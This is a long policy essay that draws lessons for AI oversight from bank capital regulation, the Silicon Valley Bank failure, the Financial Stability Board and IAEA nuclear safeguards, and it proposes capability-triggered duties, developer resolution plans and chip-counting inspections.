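Under the standard US risk weights, a US government bond counts at 0% of its value, a sound home mortgage at 50% and most business loans at 100%. A bank with $50 billion of government bonds, $100 billion of such mortgages and $50 billion of such business loans therefore has $200 billion of assets but $100 billion of risk-weighted assets (0 + 50 + 50). If it has $10.5 billion of capital, its capital ratio is 10.5%.

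### What happens when the ratio falls

In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Some gambled on even riskier loans, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, which limits a regulator's freedom to wait. The bands below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, the version for national banks current in July 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

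| Band | Total capital ratio | What the law compels |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to just under 10% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to just under 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days. It may not pay dividends, and the law limits its growth |
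| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must also take at least one stronger step, such as ordering the bank to sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | A different measure: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree that another course is better |

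The bank in the example starts with a capital ratio of 10.5% and is well capitalised. It then loses $3 billion on bad loans in one quarter, which leaves it with $7.5 billion of capital. If its risk-weighted assets are still $100 billion, its ratio is now 7.5%. That is below the "adequate" band, so the bank is undercapitalised. It stops paying dividends and has 45 days to explain how it will recover.

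Before the bank can do so, it loses another $2 billion. Its ratio is now 5.5%, so it is significantly undercapitalised and the regulator must do more than wait for the plan to work. Writing off loans would also shrink the bank's assets slightly, but not enough to change either band. If all its capital were ordinary shares, a further loss of $1.5 billion would leave $4 billion, or 2% of its $200 billion of total assets. The regulator would then normally have 90 days to take control.

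The rule also uses other ratios, and the bank's worst result determines its band. Regulators may treat a bank as one band lower if they find that it is unsafe or has not corrected a poor rating in an area such as management. This power matters because capital is a slow signal, since a loan can be going bad for months before the bank records a loss. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis.

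### Stress tests and living wills

A stress test estimates what would happen to a bank's capital in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, writes the scenario. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed used detailed data on each bank's loans to estimate how many borrowers would stop paying and how much capital would remain. All 22 banks stayed above the minimum. A bank that loses more capital in the test must hold more in ordinary times. If it falls short of that requirement, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

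Banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 because it had not let the public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to do so. The banks' complaint was reasonable, since a secret formula was determining how much capital they needed. But banks that know the formula can choose assets that do well in the test without being any safer. Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty when deciding whether to keep their test questions secret.

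A resolution plan, or living will, explains how a large bank could fail without bringing down others. It lists the parts of the business that other people depend on, the subsidiaries that own them, and the staff, contracts and computer systems needed to keep them running. Lehman had no such plan, and winding up its US brokerage took 14 years. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can reject a plan and restrict a bank that does not improve it. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short that December, they barred it from setting up new international banking units until it fixed the problems.

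Officials may still abandon a plan when they need it. Switzerland had spent years planning for the failure of Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. In March 2023, instead of following the plan, the Swiss government used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend. The planning probably helped officials understand the bank better, but they evidently did not trust the plan enough to try it during a panic.

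### Watching the whole system

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the US Treasury Secretary, brings together the heads of the main American financial regulators to look for dangers that no single regulator would see. It can also place a large nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten the financial system.

The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and had wrongly refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year no insurer or finance company remained designated. The criteria have changed with the party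 in power. Mehta notes that the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed partly reversing this in 2026.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does similar work internationally. It brings together national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and standard-setting bodies (FSB, 2026). It assesses weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates policy and checks whether members have done what they agreed to. If a government ignores a recommendation, the FSB cannot force it to comply and can do little more than report the failure.

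Its influence therefore depends on members that can compel banks at home. Basel III, the international capital standards written by a committee of central banks and supervisors, also depends on national regulators to put it into effect. American regulators proposed their version of the final part in 2023, but opposition from banks stalled it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups, which deposited large sums with it when investors were funding them generously. The group's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds issued or backed by the US government. Then interest rates rose, and the bonds lost value. If a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 pays 1.5% a year and new ones pay 4%, buyers will pay no more than about $80 for the old one.

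At the end of 2022 SVB's total capital ratio was about 16%, well above the 10% needed for the top band. The bonds it planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than the value in its accounts, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' equity. Accounting rules let banks ignore such losses on the theory that the government will eventually repay in full. SVB had lost another $2.5 billion or so on bonds it was prepared to sell. Those losses appeared in its accounts, but the rules for banks of its size let it leave them out of its regulatory capital. The risk weights did not account for the effect of interest rates on bond prices, because they reflect the chance that a borrower will not repay.

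SVB could hold the bonds until they matured only if depositors kept their money in the bank. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later, and the government protected all depositors at both banks.

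The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor. Its own review (Federal Reserve, 2023) concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming or done enough about the weaknesses they did find. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In the summer of 2022 supervisors lowered their rating of its management and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure, to get it to improve, but they had not issued it when the bank collapsed. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

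Supervisors probably had the power to treat SVB as if it were one capital band lower. Under its version of the rule, on eCFR, the Federal Reserve "may" reclassify a well-capitalised bank on supervisory grounds, but it is not required to, and a drop to "adequately capitalised" would have required very little action. A stress test might not have revealed the problem either. SVB was not due for its first one until 2024, and the main scenarios of 2022 and 2023 assumed a recession in which interest rates fell, which would have raised the value of its bonds.

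Barr also blamed a shift in supervisory policy that had reduced standards and made supervisors less assertive. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the review's conclusions about this shift its most interesting and most nebulous. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputed the blame the review placed on a 2018 loosening of rules for mid-sized banks, and pointed instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises. Rising rates did cause the losses, but every American bank faced higher rates and very few failed. Even if the 2018 changes made no difference, supervisors had written down many of the bank's weaknesses and left them unresolved.

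### Triggers that bind the regulator too

A version of prompt corrective action for AI would tie duties for developers and regulators to the results of capability tests. If evaluators could not rule out that a new model can break into well-defended systems without human help, the developer would have to submit a plan for its protections and could not release the model until a regulator approved it. If outside testers later got past those protections repeatedly, the regulator would have to limit access to the model's hacking skills to approved defenders. If the developer had not fixed the problem by a set date, the regulator would have to suspend the model. Regulators would have to decide much faster than in banking, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning.

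The companies already tie protections to findings through their own capability levels, but neither those levels nor CAISI's agreements require any official to act. Under the banking rule, a regulator must act even if the bank is popular or politically connected.

The SVB case suggests that an AI rule could also count unresolved findings, since a developer might pass its capability tests while dozens of weaknesses found by testers remained open. The rule could treat a developer as one band worse if the developer left a serious finding unresolved for, say, 60 days. The downgrade would be automatic unless supervisors gave written reasons for an exception, so they would not have to decide whether to be forceful.

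The rule would also need to cover what happens when an assumption fails. SVB looked safe as long as it never had to sell its bonds. A model may similarly look safe as long as nobody steals its weights, but a thief can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Evaluators should therefore record results for the model with and without its protections, and the result without them should determine how well the developer has to guard the weights.

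The MetLife ruling matters if a regulator chooses which companies face the strictest rules. Mehta proposes designating "Systemically Important AI Institutions" based on factors such as their computing power and how many other businesses depend on them. A company could challenge its designation, as MetLife did, by arguing that the regulator had not shown a disaster was likely, and no regulator could give a reliable probability. Congress could avoid this problem by stating in the statute that a demonstrated capability is sufficient for designation, and by saying whether the regulator must weigh the costs of designation.

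### Simulated crises for developers

Mehta would test his proposed system with exercises in which an insider tries to steal a model, or someone tampers with the software used in training. Organisers would measure how long the developer took to assess the problem, how long the intruder remained inside and how useful the developer's reports were. These exercises resemble the nuclear drills, but in bank stress tests every bank also faces the same scenario at the same time, and a poor result has consequences for the bank.

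A stress test for AI could begin with a jailbreak that works on models from four companies, all of which rent computers from the same cloud provider. Each developer would receive the same facts at the same time. The regulator would record how long each took to block the jailbreak, find the users who had already tried it and warn its competitors. A company that took three days might have to restrict access to its most dangerous capabilities until it passed a second test. Testing the companies together could also show whether all four rely on the same few engineers at the cloud provider, which an exercise at one company would not.

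Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, told finance ministers and central bankers in August 2026 that financial firms should plan for simultaneous disruption at several companies or in the technology they share, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. AI developers could join exercises that rehearse such disruption. The exercises would also show whether a bank knew whom to call.

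The scenarios should change every year, and at least one should contradict what regulators expect. The Federal Reserve's scenarios concentrated on recessions with falling interest rates, which did not prepare banks for 2023, when rising rates contributed to several bank failures.

### If a developer runs out of money

A frontier developer could go bankrupt while it still held dangerous models. Financial authorities worry about this for their own reasons. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026), a Japanese news report on the FSB's Basel meeting of 16 and 17 November, described the FSB's concern that rapidly growing debt behind AI investment could lead to defaults if AI companies' valuations or revenues disappointed.

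In an ordinary bankruptcy, a company's assets go towards paying its creditors. An AI developer's most valuable asset might be its model weights, and the highest bidder for them might be a company with poor security or a front for a foreign government. Security staff might also leave when their pay stopped. Export controls could block some sales abroad, but the developer would still need money to pay guards and engineers in the meantime.

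A resolution plan for a developer would list every copy of its most capable models, the companies hosting them and the people who hold the passwords. It would name the staff needed to keep the weights secure and set aside enough money to employ them for perhaps six months. It would identify customers that need time to switch, such as hospitals, list potential buyers for the models, and describe how the company would destroy the models if no suitable buyer appeared. Mehta proposes similar plans for retiring or interrupting dangerous models, partly because writing one reveals dependencies before a crisis.

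The plan would also help a healthy company. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled both for every user within hours. This showed that a developer can shut off access quickly but may have no way to keep serving the users who most need it. A plan agreed in advance could have named those users.

Somebody would still have to carry out the plan. California's bank regulator closed SVB on a Friday and appointed the FDIC to take it over. Depositors could access their money on Monday because the FDIC had trained staff, legal authority and an insurance fund that banks pay for. CAISI has no comparable authority or fund. A developer's failure would be manageable only if Congress gave some agency the authority to take temporary control of the weights, and if developers paid in advance for staff to guard them. Neither step would help with an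 open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

### No unit of safety, few losses and no reserve

The bank in the example had $10.5 billion of capital and lost $3 billion. The loss can be subtracted from the capital because both are measured in dollars. AI safety has no common unit for risks and safeguards, so nobody can say how many hours of testing would offset a given improvement in a model's ability to design a virus.

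Mehta tries to build a substitute from several measurements. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used in training. A is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the model can do on its own, and R is a score from 0 to 1 for how many users and other systems it can affect. If C is 10^27, A is 0.8 and R is 0.1, ECAR is 8 × 10^25. If the developer then connects the same model to many more businesses and R rises to 0.5, ECAR becomes 4 × 10^26. This is an improvement on a threshold based only on compute, because C is the same in both cases.

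But if the developer argued that A should be 0.4, the result would halve, and no auditor could prove the developer wrong. Banks have the same incentive to choose favorable assumptions when they calculate their own risk weights. International standards limit the benefit by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what a standard method would give. Mehta suggests standard tables for A and R, with companies publishing both their own result and the standard one. That would make manipulation easier to see, but it would not show that either result measured the danger. Banks can eventually check their estimates against whether borrowers repaid.

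Bank regulators also have decades of records on defaults, which let them estimate how many mortgages will go unpaid if unemployment reaches 10%. AI has produced few serious incidents and no catastrophe, so there is little data for similar estimates. Even 100 releases without a catastrophe would not rule out a 3% risk per release, which almost nobody would accept. If each release carried that risk independently, there would still be about a 5% chance of no catastrophe in 100 releases.

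The most important difference from banking is that money cannot repair the worst harms AI could cause. If a bank has enough capital, its owners bear the loss and depositors get their money back. Central banks can lend if it runs short of cash. A fund paid for by AI developers could compensate people for a stolen password or a day without electricity, but it could not bring back the victims of a pandemic. Mehta makes the related point that AI has no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending if a misaligned system spreads. AI rules must therefore create a margin of safety before harm occurs, by requiring developers to delay releases, narrow access and strengthen security while the evidence is still uncertain.

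Mehta warns that the ratios and bands he proposes might give a false impression of rigour. The danger is real, and SVB's 16% illustrates it even in an industry with audited accounts. But it is a stronger objection to putting a single score in a statute than to using bands. A band can rest on a plain finding that a supervisor can understand without a formula, such as that outsiders got past a model's protections.

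### Proposals for an AI stability board

The best-known proposal to copy the FSB came from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the developer Inflection AI. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed three international arrangements: a scientific panel, an effort to manage competition between the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to dangerous disruptions. The board would pool expertise from national regulators and try to stop an AI crisis in one country from spreading. Bremmer and Suleyman called the general approach "technoprudentialism", after the rules that protect the financial system as a whole.

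Unlike the FSB, their board would deal directly with technology companies. Under their proposal, companies would sign international agreements, although states would keep a final veto. The board would also have the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB has no similar power over banks. Governments would have to grant the board this power by treaty, and it would work only if the board acted before people had copied the model.

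The idea returned at the G7 summit in June 2026, days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Sam Altman suggested an international forum to set standards for advanced AI. According to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Canadian prime minister Mark Carney compared it to the FSB, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that participants who followed the rules would get access to the technology. This would give them an incentive to comply that the FSB does not offer. It would also give the United States and the companies that own the models considerable power over everyone else.

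OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the forum as a place for democratic countries. The FSB includes China because a banking crisis in Shanghai would spread to other countries. A forum without China might reach agreement sooner, but it would leave out the country with the most notable models after the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called for governments and civil society to help write the standards and for the standards to be enforceable, which would go beyond what the FSB can do.

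The FSB itself is not about to become the AI board. Its October 2026 guidance on AI is for financial firms that use the technology, and RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* noted that the FSB had not designed it specifically for the risks of frontier models. In a bolder letter in August, Bailey urged governments to make the safe release of such models a priority and warned that many had no procedures for managing it. This lack of national oversight is the main weakness of any copy of the FSB. The FSB coordinates regulators that can inspect and close banks, but most countries have no agency that can inspect or close an AI developer.

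Governments may not create a stronger body until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, written by a former G20 negotiator, was more hopeful about how fast governments can act, noting that countries quickly founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The FSB's history supports both views. G20 leaders established it in April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman failed, but they built it from the Financial Stability Forum, a weaker body that had been meeting since 1999.

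## International inspection of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send inspectors to a country, whereas the Financial Stability Board can criticise a government that ignores its advice but has no inspectors. IAEA inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons, and the agency calls these checks safeguards. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and checked over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually mean these inspections, not the agency's separate role in accident notification.

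### From the plant operator to the agency

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each must also sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 2024 there were 182 of these agreements in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agreement binds the state, not the company that runs a plant, so the state needs a national authority to make rules for operators, collect their figures and pass them to the IAEA.

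Suppose a company builds a factory to make reactor fuel. The national authority sends the design to the IAEA before any nuclear material arrives, and inspectors check that the building matches the drawings. The agency then chooses the points where the operator must measure what enters, leaves and stays. The operator records every delivery and shipment, and about once a year it measures all the nuclear material on the site. The authority reports these results to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the factory's records, count and weigh some of the containers, and send samples to the agency's laboratory in Austria. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras.

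Inspectors did not always make independent measurements. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. IAEA inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings. The plant's customers were more careful, because their payments depended on how much material the plant recovered. Their agents began sending samples to independent laboratories, and the IAEA later did the same.

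### Eight kilograms and one month

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the agency has defined a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the type of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. A significant quantity allows for losses during manufacture, so it is more than the smallest amount that can explode.

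The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, assuming the state had already built and tested everything else. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition. Those goals may be longer for a state that the agency believes has no undeclared material.

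| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

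Under the first row's figures, a state could finish the parts weeks before the agency's deadline for detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) makes this criticism and adds that even prompt detection would leave diplomats too little time to stop the work. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had also proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth of the agency's values. An advisory group suggested the agency's figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency has kept the quantities despite every objection since.

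In 2000, the agency fully met its own goals for timely detection at only 85% of the facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD, 2017).

### The accounting equation

To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors compare the stock that a plant should have with the stock that it measures:

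material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 700 kg and ships 650 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If it measures 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

When inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, the amount that seems to be missing should be zero. It almost never is for liquids and powders, because some material sticks inside pipes and every measurement has an error. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, for example, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them. This removed undissolved particles, so any plutonium in them went unmeasured. Ehinger and Johnson report that this probably added to the amount that seemed to be missing.

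These errors matter much more at a big plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). The Japanese power industry puts the figure at 6,600 kg, and in early 2023 the plant was still unfinished and 25 years late, as SRS Watch (2023) reported. The IAEA glossary gives an expected standard error of 1% for this kind of plant, which on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

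If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing, they must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 standard errors). If the state steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%. The chance reaches 90% only if the state steals about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the agency's measure.

With more frequent accounting, inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a large theft. A monthly balance would cover about 667 kg, so a 1% error would be about 7 kg. But a state could still take 700 grams a month and have a significant quantity within the year.

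### Seals and cameras

A camera at the door of a plutonium store records a container leaving whether it holds 8 kg or 80 kg, so the 1% measurement error does not affect it. A seal on a full container lets inspectors see on their next visit whether anyone has opened it, so they do not have to measure the contents again. The IAEA treats accounting as its fundamental measure and seals and cameras as important complements.

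Each check also makes it harder to cheat on the others. If a state replaced real fuel assemblies with dummies, they would pass a count but fail a radiation measurement. A state might also borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection to make the accounts balance, but a camera at the other plant would have recorded the material leaving. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from paper charts that tracked the contents of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson note that an operator would have found it very hard to forge so many charts consistently.

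### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These checks all start from what a state has declared, and before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had exploited this by running a large secret weapons programme, partly close to the research sites they had been visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Checks on Iraq's declared material could not reveal the programme because it used undeclared material in other buildings.

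Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA adopted in 1997. A state that accepts it must give the agency more information, including about work that involves no nuclear material, and let inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces and test the dust, because traces of enriched uranium are hard to remove completely. These measures are meant to check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

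The Protocol is voluntary. In 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, listed a small amount of plutonium that it said it had separated on one occasion. The chemistry of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two sites that might have held the waste, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council only urged it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested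 a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's programme, but in North Korea they found the discrepancy within months. Enforcement failed there. Better seals and cameras would not have helped, because the governments on the Security Council already knew enough to act but could not agree on what to do.

Under the IAEA's statute, its 35-nation board is to report to the UN Security Council any state that breaks its safeguards agreement. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, which takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. This worked for a time against Iran. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. A 2015 agreement suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's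 nuclear programme, but they came back in 2025 after negotiations failed.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, this time because it had not explained uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The board then postponed its report to the Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted for the report only on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

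The agency estimates that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, its most worrying material. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, just over ten significant quantities. The agency similarly estimates that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the agency believes that more than 200 kg is at one site.

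Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported on 13 November that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but had no access to any other facility. They still do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and they were due to visit the next day. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has proposed that Iran let inspectors back in gradually. Iran argues that bombing has made safe access to the damaged sites impossible and that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

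The agency now reports that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that this is not evidence that it has. The problem was at first one of enforcement, because the agency had found the traces but could not get an explanation for them. It is now also a detection problem, because the war and Iran's refusals have left inspectors with an 18-month-old estimate.

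### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA in 2023. Sam Altman suggested a body like the regulator of American nuclear plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). According to Brundage in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, inspectors might locate the largest data centres, check that no chips are missing and that nobody has taken model weights out on a memory stick, and test the models against safety standards.

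Most proposals start with chips because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised ones, which very few factories can make. Chips are also much easier to account for than plutonium. Each is a separate object with a serial number, so the accounting equation gives an exact answer. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors count 114,000, 1,000 are missing and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

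If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in American state laws, while 25,000 chips would need about four months. Inspectors who counted the chips every month would therefore have a good chance of discovering a large theft before the thief had trained a new frontier model.

Counting chips shows where they are, but not whether their owner is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), one of the most thorough studies of the problem, proposes six layers of checks. Some would rely on features of the chips, some on equipment outside them, and others on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several of the ideas come directly from nuclear inspections. Cameras would show whether anyone had moved a chip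 or tampered with the monitoring equipment, and inspectors would compare each data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms of undeclared chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor the gates through which chips enter and leave, and estimates that this would be feasible in less than two years. The idea comes from START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, under which American inspectors checked what left a Russian missile factory.

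*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a more drastic proposal, a draft treaty that would put inspectors permanently in declared data centres. They would measure power, heat and network traffic to work out what the chips were doing. If the treaty's technical body decided these methods could not rule out a forbidden use, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. By contrast, when nuclear inspectors cannot verify Iran's uranium stock, they can only report this, and Iran keeps the uranium. A switch-off rule would give the inspected country a reason to cooperate, but somebody would still have to enforce the rule.

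Hidden data centres would be the AI version of Iraq's secret programme. Lawfare discussed proposals to allow the most advanced AI research only at a single international facility, and noted that governments would need a way to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere. Secret data centres may be easier to detect than secret uranium enrichment plants. Cochran cites an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square metres. The 25,000 chips in the example would need perhaps 35 megawatts, at least 350 times as much power, and would give all of it off as heat.

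### The critics' case

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI is too intangible for inspections like the IAEA's, particularly as more developers publish their models. It prefers a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that anyone can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in a few places. Chips are only one input to AI, and better algorithms can partly replace them. Companies also want their models to spread because that is how they make money.

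The point about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades and the IAEA does not try to keep it secret. The IAEA controls the material, which is the part that is hard to get, and chips could play the same role for AI. Americans could use review in the style of the Food and Drug Administration to learn whether a product is safe to sell, but the Chinese government could not use it to learn what an American company was training in private.

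The point about algorithms is much stronger. The efficiency gains that weaken compute thresholds would also let a secret project use fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Developers are also learning to spread training over many small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that this would make hidden clusters harder to find. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners would still help. But if someone could train a dangerous model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks on AI chips would no longer work.

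The AI Frontiers article also objects that AI's strategic value is continuous, with no equivalent of the moment when a state acquires a bomb. Nobody has agreed on how much computing power is dangerous, or on a level of capability that could serve as a threshold instead. This need not prevent inspections, since the agency's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is itself a convention, and its critics think it is about eight times too high. But a compute threshold needs regular updating, whereas the physics of plutonium does not change.

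### Copies, companies and exempt states

A more serious difference from plutonium is that model weights can be copied. Stealing a fuel assembly leaves an empty space, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so every chip, seal and count would still be in order. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Joint monitoring of a data centre's network traffic might catch a large transfer, but it would not catch someone carrying out a drive by hand.

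The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection goals on how long a state needs to turn stolen material into a weapon. Someone who stole chips would need months to train a new frontier model, but stolen weights could be running on other computers the same day, and no inspection schedule could detect the theft in time. Chip accounting can therefore help enforce limits on training, but preventing the theft of weights depends on the developer's own security.

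States are the parties to the safeguards system, but private companies own most American data centres and models. Private ownership need not rule out inspection, because private companies also run nuclear plants, and national authorities act as intermediaries between them and the IAEA. The United States has no such authority for AI. CAISI cannot require anyone to report how many chips they have, so the US government could not currently make a declaration for inspectors to check.

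Companies would also worry about trade secrets, but the nuclear precedent is encouraging. In the early 1980s six countries agreed on how to inspect centrifuge plants, whose designs are commercially valuable. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced, under procedures meant to limit what they learned about the design. A similar agreement might let inspectors confirm that a group of chips was running an approved model without seeing the model's weights. Engineers would first have to develop much of the equipment.

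The treaty also lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, keep them and choose which civilian facilities the agency can inspect. Ehinger and Johnson note that the American, French, British and Russian plants that made plutonium for weapons were outside the system. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. An AI agency with the same exemptions would leave out the United States and China, which train most frontier models, while inspecting dozens of countries that cannot train one.

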